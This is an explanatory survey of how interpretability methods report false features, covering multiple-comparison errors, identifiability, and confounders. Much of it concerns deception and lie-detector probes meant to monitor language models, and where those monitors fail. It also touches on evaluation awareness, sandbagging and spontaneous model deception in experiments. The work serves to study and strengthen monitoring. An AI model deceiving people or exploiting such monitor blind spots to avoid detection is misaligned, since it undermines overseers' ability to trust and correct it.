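# Spurious and over-fitted features in deep networks: how feature-identification methods are fooled, and the safeguards

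## Features, and five ways a reported feature can be false

Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of their work involves looking for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as the mood of a film review or the location of a city. Researchers use features to explain a model's answers, monitor it for lying or bias, and change what it does. Some reported features are false because the method has fitted noise or found something other than what the researchers named. The usual accuracy figures often look fine even in these cases.

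Neuroscience had this problem first. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have felt. They tested each of 8,064 voxels (the small blocks that make up the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between photographs and rest, and kept those with a p-value below 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

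The error was a missing correction for multiple comparisons. When there is nothing to find, a threshold of 0.001 still lets through about one test in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should yield about eight false positives. The analysis also smooths the image, which spreads noise across neighbouring voxels, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. No voxel remained significant when the team controlled either the chance of any false positive or the expected share of false positives among the detections, even with the limit relaxed to 0.25. The journal version by Bennett and colleagues distinguishes this error from the "non-independence error", where an analyst picks voxels because they correlate strongly with a task and then reports that correlation as the size of the effect. The missing correction alone was enough to produce the salmon result. About a quarter of the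 relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* reported no correction.

In the position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues compare the salmon study to interpretability research on neural networks. They think the comparison, if anything, understates the problems in interpretability, because a standard correction removed the false result in the salmon study but fixes only some of the errors in work on networks.

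### Activations, directions and three families of method

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called an activation. A language model computes one activation per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). An activation h with N numbers is a point in N-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another vector w of N numbers, and the dot product w·h measures how far h lies along it.

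Many methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites evidence from Marks and Tegmark, who found linear structure separating true from false statements across datasets, and from Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that mediates a chat model's refusals. The paper leaves open when such a direction captures a stable concept and when it captures a correlation that holds only in some contexts.

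Probes and concept vectors need labels. A researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activations, and fits a small classifier to them, usually a linear one with the score s(h) = w·h + b, where h is the activation. The simplest method skips the fitting and sets w to the mean activation of the inputs with the concept minus the mean of those without it. A concept vector is a direction like w that researchers use to estimate how strongly the network's output depends on the concept.

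The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

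z = σ(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b′

where x is the activation, x̂ the reconstruction, and σ a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one unit, called a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. There are many more latents than numbers in the activation. Training balances two aims, accurate reconstruction and few active latents:

minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

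The second term adds up the sizes of the entries of z, and λ sets how heavily that sum is penalised. The currently popular TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries, minimising ‖x − x̂‖² subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ k, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. Neither version includes human concepts in its objective. People name the latents afterwards by looking at the inputs on which each one fires.

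An attribution map estimates which parts of an input mattered for a particular output. The method gives every pixel or word a contribution score eᵢ, chosen so that the sum of eᵢxᵢ approximates the network's output near the input x, relative to some baseline such as a blank image. The result is often a heat map over a picture. The map shows where the important parts are but not what they represent, so a reader who names a feature from a bright patch is interpreting the map.

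### Five errors

The simplest error is that a feature fits chance, as in the salmon study. *Dead Salmons* reproduces this error with BERT, a 2018 language model, after setting all its weights to random values so that it has learned nothing. The team ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, split each layer into its principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), and tested every component for correlation with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were "significant" at p < 0.05, but the team deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons and does not expect these weak correlations to survive a correction. Such a feature is over-fitted, meaning that it matches accidents of the sample and fails on new data of the same kind.

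New data of the same kind won't expose a false feature if the whole dataset shares a quirk. Several groups have trained probes for evaluation awareness, a language model's internal representation that it is being tested, by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary users' requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) had a model rewrite ordinary requests into benchmark layout, for instance as multiple-choice questions. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then classed 94.5% of them as evaluation. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the layout, left that figure near zero, so the probe was detecting layout. Training on data that varied layout and purpose independently reduced the error to 7.2%. However, the test items came from the same four sources as the training items, so the probe could still be relying partly on some other characteristic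 of those sources.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) separates chance from quirk more cleanly. Noël built evaluation directions from 36 pairs of prompt wordings wrapped around identical task text. Two directions from the same wording, computed on separate halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so chance had almost no effect. Two directions from different wordings of the same concept had a cosine of only 0.37, and just 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings. A researcher who compared halves of the items with a single wording would have wrongly concluded that the direction was reliable.

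Sometimes the confounder, the property that varies together with the label, also occurs with the concept outside the dataset. Diners who like the food tend to like the service, so the two sentiments will be correlated in any representative collection of restaurant reviews. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes for sentiment about the service on reviews in which food and service sentiment agreed 90% of the time, then tested them with edits that changed only the sentiment about the food. In Qwen2.5-7B, among probes statistically tied with the best one (AUROC 0.966), these edits shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good-service and bad-service reviews.

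AUROC cannot catch this, and Klein shows why in a few lines. Let T be 1 if the service was good and 0 if not, let N be the same for the food, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T, s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every good-service review scores at least 1 and every bad-service review scores at most α < 1. Both scores rank every good-service review above every bad-service review, so both have an AUROC of 1. But only s₂ changes when the food changes and the service stays the same.

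Klein also found that correlations in the training sample corrupt a probe whether or not they hold in the world. In natural product reviews, first-person phrasing is unrelated to sentiment, while negation ("not", "never") goes with complaints. When the training sample tied both equally to sentiment, the probes absorbed first-person phrasing at least as much as negation. Quirks and companions can therefore both produce a spurious feature, one that tracks something correlated with the named concept. A quirk is easier to notice because its correlation will probably disappear in data from another source, where a companion's will probably persist. The distinctions between concepts can be fine, as with probes for dishonesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight published truth, lie and deception probes, which differ mostly in their training data. Some that their developers present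 as deception probes have the training signal of a lie detector.

A feature can also be real, and be the right concept, without being something the network computed. *Dead Salmons* used linear regression to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on their names. At the embedding layer, the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors, the regression already explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Presumably places near each other occur in similar texts and so get similar embeddings. When the team gave all the later layers random weights, the regression still explained about 38% at the final layer. Someone who compared the trained model only with guessing would therefore credit its layers with geographic information that was mostly already in the embeddings. The trained model's last layers did beat the random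 ones, and only that margin can be attributed to what the layers learned. Attribution maps have a similar problem. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that they can stay visually plausible after someone randomises the network's weights.

Finally, the feature may be present but unused. A probe detects information in an activation whether or not the network uses it. For example, Pythia's activations may well contain the longitude of Paris while the model completes a sentence about French cooking, but that wouldn't show that the longitude affected its choice of the next word. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in 2021 that probes recover such unused properties. Finding out whether the network uses a feature requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes the feature from the activations to see whether the output changes.

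A reported feature can also look wrong but be true, which is different from all five of these errors. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia from a marker that one hospital prints on its chest X-rays. An attribution map that highlights the marker looks like nonsense but is correct. The network has learned a shortcut and needs repair. Editing only the cue distinguishes a true report from a false one. If removing the marker changes the diagnosis, the network relies on the marker. In the restaurant example, the edit changed the probe's score, which shows how the probe behaves but not what the language model itself does with food and service.

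### Many explanations that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues, in *Dead Salmons*, trace much of this fragility to a lack of what statisticians call identifiability. A statistical model assigns a probability distribution P_θ over the data to every value of a parameter θ, and it is identifiable if

θ ≠ θ′ ⟹ P_θ ≠ P_θ′

A model is identifiable if different parameter values never predict exactly the same data. The same definition can be applied to a network, with explanations in place of parameter values. If two incompatible explanations predict the same observations, no amount of those observations can show which is correct, and the one a method returns depends arbitrarily on its settings. In the paper, researchers apply the definition by fixing the questions they put to the network, the kinds of explanation they allow, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed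 explanation has the smallest expected error, counting explanations that differ only by a harmless symmetry as the same.

The paper's worked example can be checked by hand. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X. Switching off either node alone leaves the output correct, so the explanations "A", "B" and "A and B together" all reproduce the behaviour without error. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves A and B tied, and because swapping the two nodes doesn't change the network, only an arbitrary preference could break the tie. Interventions can distinguish the explanations. If A is forced to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation "B" predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out "A" in the same way, which leaves only "A and B together".

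It is harder to say how common this is in real networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them perfectly onto the network. The count of 85 is inflated, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Networks trained on several logic gates at once also allowed fewer explanations, which is a reason not to extrapolate these numbers to language models. But across the network sizes they tried, no network had exactly one circuit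 interpretation.

A two-dimensional example shows the ambiguity for SAEs. Take the activation (2, 1) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation equals both 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) and 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). Each decomposition is exact and uses two latents, so a TopK objective with k = 2 scores them equally, but they disagree about which features are present. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition that rules out such ties. It states that if every set of 2m dictionary directions is linearly independent, then a code with at most m active entries is unique. Three directions in a plane fail this condition for m = 2, and checking it for a large dictionary is computationally intractable. Nelson and colleagues prove that the ambiguity can persist even when the dictionary is perfectly stable, because for some dictionaries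 any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents. The proof shows only that such dictionaries exist, and how closely trained dictionaries resemble them is an empirical question.

For a fixed job on fixed data, an explanation seems good enough if it predicts and controls the network well enough for that job, even if rival explanations do too. *Dead Salmons* shares much of this pragmatism. But the choice between rivals matters when the data shift. The scores s₁ and s₂ are interchangeable until the data include a restaurant with good food and terrible service, which is the kind of restaurant the service score was meant to identify.

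Dataset quirks and companions are failures of identifiability in the full sense. "The probe measures service" and "the probe measures service plus some food" would give the same AUROC, however many reviews of the same kind are added. Telling them apart requires reviews that praise the food and criticize the service, or the reverse, and the probe must be scored separately on those reviews.

Fitting chance is an estimation error, which shrinks with more data or a proper correction, although it is more likely when many explanations are equally good. Inherited features aren't caused by non-identifiability either. The coordinates really are decodable from Pythia's activations, and the mistake is crediting the trained layers with them. The paper's classification is therefore more accurate than its discussion. The classification lists estimation error, and the mismatch between what a method measures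 and what the researcher claims, as problems separate from non-identifiability, while the discussion calls non-identifiability a "common root cause" of the failures the paper surveys.

Features that a network encodes but does not use only partly count as false. Decoding a concept with a probe is not enough evidence to report that the network uses it. The obvious remedy is to intervene, by removing the feature and checking whether the network's output changes. But if two redundant pathways carry the feature, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

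## Building labelled data that separates the concept from its correlates

Probes and concept vectors pick up whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The first chance to prevent a spurious feature therefore comes when a researcher assembles the examples. Suppose someone wants a probe for lying and collects 500 lies and 500 honest answers from a language model. The lies happen to be short, so that length agrees with the label in 95% of cases:

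| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 475 | 25 |
| Honest | 25 | 475 |

A probe that measures only length scores 95% on a test set with the same proportions. It scores 5% if the relation is reversed, with 95% of the lies long and 95% of the honest answers short, and 50% if all four cells have equal numbers. AUROC changes in the same way. On the first test set, a random lie is shorter than a random honest answer with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the two tie with probability 0.095. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.95. On the reversed set, it is 0.05.

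A probe can even score above 95% and still fail on most of the examples where length and label disagree. Suppose it gets all 950 examples right where the two agree, but only 20 of the 50 where they disagree. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but its error rate on those 50 is 60%. An ordinary test set contains few such examples, so they have little effect on overall accuracy.

The post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias bias in bios* describes a case with real text. Marks and colleagues trained a probe to predict people's professions from a small language model's activations, on data where gender predicted profession perfectly. On a test set where gender did not predict profession, the probe was 63% accurate, while a probe trained on data without the link reached 93%. Gender alone would have given 50%, so the biased probe had learned only a little about profession.

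### Which of two correlated properties a probe learns

A little algebra shows why the probe leaned towards one property. Let A be +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, and let B be +1 for a short answer and −1 for a long one. Suppose each property shifts the average activation by its own vector:

h = m + A·a + B·b

If A and B always agree in training, the difference between the class means points along a + b. A long lie has A = +1 and B = −1, so it sits at a − b from the midpoint, and its score is

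(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The probe classifies an example as a lie only if lying shifts the activations more than length does, and adding more data of the same kind won't change that.

If A and B agree in a share p of the examples, and the classes are the same size, the difference of means points along a + (2p − 1)b. At 95% agreement that is a + 0.9b, close to the a + b that perfect correlation gives. At 50% the b term vanishes, which is why it helps to "cross" the confounder with the label by including equal numbers of examples of all four combinations of A and B. Even with crossed data, if the network represents the two properties along overlapping directions, so that a·b isn't zero, a probe that points along a still responds to length. A fitted classifier can do better, because examples of all four combinations allow it to tilt away from b.

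Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, are consistent with this. Researchers took 37 two-valued text features, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and false or accurate. They trained probes on passages in which two features always coincided, then tested which feature the probes followed when the two disagreed. From the results they gave each feature a single "strength", similar to a chess rating. The difference in strength predicted which feature a probe followed in 96.5% of the pairs left out of the fit, and strength closely tracked how far a feature moved the activations. The strongest features included language and leetspeak (digits in place of some letters), which mark a whole passage. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest.

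That ranking is a problem for anyone building a safety monitor, because a probe trained to detect one concept will usually learn a feature that accompanies it instead. Making the weaker feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a flagrant lie, reversed the result in only one of 663 probe comparisons. Telling the model in the prompt which feature mattered also had little effect on the probes. Adding examples in which the features disagreed did help, and their absolute number mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers added a full third combination of the two features to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifiers correctly labelled the missing fourth combination for 69% of feature pairs. Most of the failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. An AI system ran much of this work and nobody reviewed its code in detail,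 so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the algebra. However, the probe ranking was nearly identical in four other models.

### Lie detectors that follow the prompt

Truth has many correlates in a language model's output, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives the most detailed account of how they affect probes. The paper counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says in its default assistant role, even when the model is playing a character who believes the statement. The team chose this definition for safety reasons, since users are exposed to a falsehood whatever the model was doing internally.

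The team wrote system prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are contemporary, such as a flat-earther, five are fictional, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and five are historical, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. The prompts describe the character without telling the model how to answer. Each character got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs are wrong, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. A language model filtered out questions where an answer didn't take the intended side, and the first author checked the rest by hand. That left 1,486 questions and 8,916 answers.

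Most of the published probes separated true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer in this dataset follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe that detected only role-play would have an AUROC of 1. Several of the probes were trained on data with the same flaw, in which the classes sometimes differed only in an instruction to be honest or to lie.

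To fix this, the team put both answers after the same character prompt, so that the system prompt carries no information about the label. They took the true answer that the model had given as the assistant, inserted it as the conspiracy theorist's reply, and recorded the activations. They call this shared-persona prefill. It introduces new correlations that run against truth, because the true answer is less likely for a model in character and goes against the system prompt. A probe that relies on likelihood or obedience will therefore rank the answers backwards and score below 0.5.

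Inserting text that the model wouldn't have written might itself disturb a probe, so the team also inserted both answers after the assistant prompt as a control. One probe reads the model's activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" It scored 0.328 after the character prompts and 0.991 after the assistant prompt, so something specific to the character prompts must cause its failure.

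To find out what, the team built three test sets, each of which sets truth against one suspected confounder:

- **Likelihood** (200 answers). The model sees a quiz in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. By the last question, the wrong answer was more likely than the right one in every pair.
- **Persona belief** (200 answers). The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her, so a true answer doesn't disobey anything.
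- **Instruction compliance** (400 answers). The model must give a sum in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets, (13), and the wrong one in square brackets, [11]. In other items the prompt demands round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't give the label away.

These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. The first two columns of figures use the persona answers, the first with each answer's original system prompt and the second with the shared character prompt.

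| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
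| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
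| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance set, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.5, and the exception was backwards on two of the other tests. One of the probes that scored below 0.5 was trained on true and false answers to identical prompts, so the prompt could not predict the label. Its training set was the largest of all, with 129,776 answers. Its score barely fell when the answers shared a prompt (from 0.906 to 0.901), but it scored only 0.032 on the compliance set. The false answers in its training data contradicted information in the system prompt, so the probe may have learned to treat departing from the prompt as lying. Matching the prompts removed one confounder, but this other one remained despite the size of the dataset.

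The paper attributes the shared-prompt failures to the probes tracking likelihood and compliance, but the table only partly supports this. If failing the compliance test meant failing whenever telling the truth meant disobeying the prompt, the probes trained on identical prompts and on statements in chat format should both have collapsed in the second column too, but neither did. Perhaps breaking a rule about brackets and stepping out of character are represented quite differently in the activations. The paper claims only that these confounders explain the failures "at least partly", which seems right.

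### A probe built to pass, and a probe that passed anyway

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, so its advantage comes mostly from its training data. The data cover three topics (the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the symbols of chemical elements) in three equally common formats. Two are plain statements, affirmative and negated, half of them false. In the third, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the correct answer to the question is "Yes", or the reverse. The data include both answers, each labelled by whether it is factually correct. The model gave the obedient false answer more than 99% of the probability it assigned to the two options, so in this format the true answer is both unlikely and contrary to the system prompt.

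The team also removed the parts one at a time. Including the forced-opposite questions, one extra format that took little work to add, raised the probe's score from 0.885 to 0.975 on the shared prompts and from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance, even when the probe was trained on only the two topics the older probe had used. Reading the activation at the token that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last token of the statement, by itself raised the simplest probe's score from 0.628 to 0.900 on the original persona answers.

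The team concedes that the perfect scores on the confounder tests are expected, because it designed the probe's training data to produce them. The persona results are better evidence, because that data contains no characters and no astrology. But on all three models the new probe scored lowest on a fictional character, and on Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 for the British wizard on shared prompts. The team suggests that models are trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

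The most worrying result came from Gemma 4, where the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 with the original prompts, on likelihood and on persona belief, and 0.990 on compliance. Although it had passed every test for a named confounder, it scored 0.171 on shared prompts, ranking most true answers below false ones. Some other property must be negatively correlated with truth in those conversations, and nobody has identified it.

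Results also do not carry over from one model to another. With the same training data, the probe trained on identical prompts scored 0.032 on compliance with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. A researcher who adopts a published dataset has to rerun the confounder tests on their own model.

### Near-perfect scores for detecting an instruction

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion by checking whether the examples labelled deceptive in a dataset were actually lies. The main dataset pairs 1,000 factual questions with an instruction to answer either honestly or falsely. Probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out questions. However, the models didn't always follow the instruction, and in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given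 the right answer.

A probe for lying should treat failed lies, where the model was told to lie but didn't, differently from real lies. In the largest model, the probe separated real lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 1.000, and failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. It may have been detecting the instruction to lie, or it may have been detecting an intention to deceive that was present even when the lie didn't come out, which could be useful for monitoring. Kumar thinks the first explanation is more likely, but the data can't rule out either.

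The probes transferred poorly between datasets. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe scored 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark in which a model's answer contradicts its separately estimated belief. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.753 on MASK. Retraining each probe at the layer that suited the target dataset did not improve transfer on average. As in the reversed table at the start, a score as low as 0.147 means some property the probe relies on accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in the other.

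Kumar also had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. On these answers, the average score of the 27-billion-parameter model's probe dropped to 0.485. Kumar then trained probes on the plain data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The average was 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

Most of this gain comes from a change of layer, although Kumar's summary presents it as a jump from chance to near perfection. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 the probe without any style training already scored 0.921 on the same unseen styles. The fair estimate of what the four styles added is therefore 0.062, which is still useful for so little work. Adding styles also leaves the larger problem unsolved. The honest and deceptive examples in every style still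 differ in their instructions, so the probe may just have become more robust at detecting the instruction to lie.

### Where the examples come from

One way to separate deception from the instruction to deceive is to collect lies the model was not told to tell. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, built datasets of spontaneous and instructed deception for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the spontaneous dataset, the scenario gives the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and another language model judges from the reply whether it did. Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception.

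The gap widened when the probes were used to classify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed examples identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but classified 99.5% of the honest replies correctly. A researcher who checked only the false-alarm rate would have thought they worked well.

Luikham offers two explanations. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that finds them will also find the blatant ones. Alternatively, the asymmetry may come more from the labelling than from the deception itself. A judge labelled the spontaneous replies by their content, but the others were labelled according to the instruction, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect the instruction. Kumar's result favours the second explanation. Both datasets came from machine-written scenarios and one model, so the size of the asymmetry may not hold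 for other data or models.

The experiments in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* started with a single dataset of role-played deception. A probe trained on it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the target datasets, but restricted to the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play activations, reached AUROCs from 0.869 to 0.950, so the information was present and the role-play data had led the first probe to the wrong directions.

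The researchers then had a language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each direction, describe the contrast, and rate how well it would carry over to other settings. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. These improvements are 78% and 25% of the gain from selecting directions with the target labels. The method is a decent fallback, but it helped little on sandbagging, the dataset least like the training data.

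### Honest examples that look dishonest

The tests so far mostly measure whether a probe ranks true answers above false ones. A monitor also needs to avoid flagging harmless text that resembles its target. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, wrote examples that superficially resemble deception and labelled them all honest. They ran these examples through two deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025, one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on role-play.

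Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the examples in which the model was sarcastic, played "wrong answers only", or recited a line as an actor in rehearsal. The recital set reuses false replies from the original role-play data word for word, so only the framing changes. Both probes did better, with false positive rates below 36%, when the model paraphrased or translated such a reply, or spoke as an alien. The alien set may be easier than it sounds, since the paper's sample answer correctly names Russia as the largest country. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers the model gave as a medieval peasant, while the other probe flagged 4%.

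Whether these are errors depends on what the probe is for. Gupta and colleagues want to detect intent to deceive, so they label the sincere peasant honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* labels the medieval physician's false answers as lies because they contradict the model's default belief. No probe can satisfy both sets of labels, because both characters say false things without intending to deceive. Much of the disagreement over whether deception probes work comes from such differences in what counts as deception, and more data won't settle it. The researcher has to decide which near misses count as negatives before collecting any data.

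### The same problem in images

Image researchers met the dependence on example sets earlier, with concept vectors. The standard score, called TCAV, estimates how much a class depends on a concept. For every image of the class, it checks whether a tiny step along the concept vector v would raise the network's output f for that class:

TCAV = share of the class's images for which ∇f(h)·v > 0

where h is the image's activation and ∇f(h) is the direction that raises f fastest. The score inherits any fault in v.

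Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. From each collection, they computed vectors for the 32 concepts labelled in both. The vectors detected their concepts well, with mean AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.08. The team also used each collection to name 123 neurons, and 60 of them got very different names. For example, one neuron was labelled a "pool table" detector using ADE20k and a "horse" detector using Pascal.

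The collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and a simpler method that explains classes by correlation listed "dog" as important for recognising corn fields when it used Pascal. A low cosine between the two vectors shows that a high AUROC leaves the direction almost undetermined. It doesn't prove that either vector is wrong, because many directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions can separate the same two sets of images. Noël's differently worded prompts were a milder case of the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

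Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested the effect of correlated concepts with synthetic images, for which they knew the right answer. They trained one network on images where colour and shape were independent, and another on images where every red object was a triangle, though triangles also came in other colours. They computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" and found that only stripes and triangles scored high in the first network, while red also scored high in the second. The second network found all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, so the team concludes that it probably wasn't using red and that the score was misleading.

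That argument is incomplete because every red shape in the second set of images is a triangle, so a network could treat red as evidence for a triangle and never make a mistake on those images. The network should also be tested on a striped red square, the combination in the empty cell of the table. If it classifies the square as a striped triangle, the TCAV score described the network accurately.

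The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues trained concept vectors for clinical signs of melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifiers behind the vectors were 50% to 65% accurate when the negatives were random images, and 60% to 75% accurate when the negatives were images that experts had marked as lacking the sign. The choice of negatives also affects what the vector represents. A vector trained to separate irregular streaks from random skin images could represent streaks of any kind, irregularity, or whatever else those patients had in common. As with the text features, possible confounders were easier to detect than the concept. Classifiers for possible confounders, such as a ruler in the picture, were 80% to 90% accurate.

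*ICON decomposition* (2026) still lists both problems among the known faults of concept vectors: the scores shift with the choice of examples, and the vectors absorb the contribution of correlated concepts. Adding examples only partly fixes the first problem. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found experimentally that larger concept sets make the vector more stable, but the TCAV score can stay noisy because it counts the signs of the directional derivatives and ignores their sizes. Adding examples with the same confounder doesn't fix the second problem, because the more stable vector still includes the confounder.

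### Assembling the examples

The order of work matters because each step is hard to fix later. After settling the definition and its near misses, a researcher should list everything else that might differ between the classes. Gupta and colleagues suggest writing down two to five rival explanations before running anything. For text, the list should include topic, length, layout, tone and prompt wording. For honesty-related concepts, it should also include the system prompt, the likelihood of the answer, and whether the answer follows its instructions. A simple check is to predict the label from each listed item alone. If length alone gives an AUROC of 0.9, a probe's AUROC of 0.95 is very little evidence that it detects the concept.

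The next step is to cross the listed confounders with the label. Crossing them fully takes a lot of data, since five two-valued confounders and a two-valued label make 64 cells to fill. For a difference of means, the direction with several confounders is a + (2p₁ − 1)b₁ + (2p₂ − 1)b₂ + …, so it is enough for each confounder on its own to agree with the label half the time. This fails when properties interact, but it is far better than leaving the confounders unbalanced. Using two answers to the same prompt, one for each label, balances everything about the prompt at once. Where a cell is empty in natural data, as with true answers that disobey an instruction, the researcher can write the examples, as in the forced-opposite questions. If there isn't time to balance every confounder, the ones that move the activations furthest should come first.

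The next step is to vary the style and source of the examples. Each style and source must supply both classes in the same proportions, or it becomes a new confounder. Adding four styles was enough to help with unseen ones. For sources, the evidence favours examples where the behaviour arises without an instruction and the label is based on the content of the reply.

Finally, researchers should hold out a whole dataset, preferably one that other people built with another labelling method, because a random split gives the test set the same quirks as the training set. They should also report separate scores for the cells in which the confounders and the label disagree. A score well below 0.5 is a reason to look for a property whose correlation with the label has reversed. Without such a dataset, the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 would have looked finished. A researcher who changes the training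 data in response to the held-out result needs a new held-out dataset for the final test.

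## Fitting probes and selecting features without over-fitting

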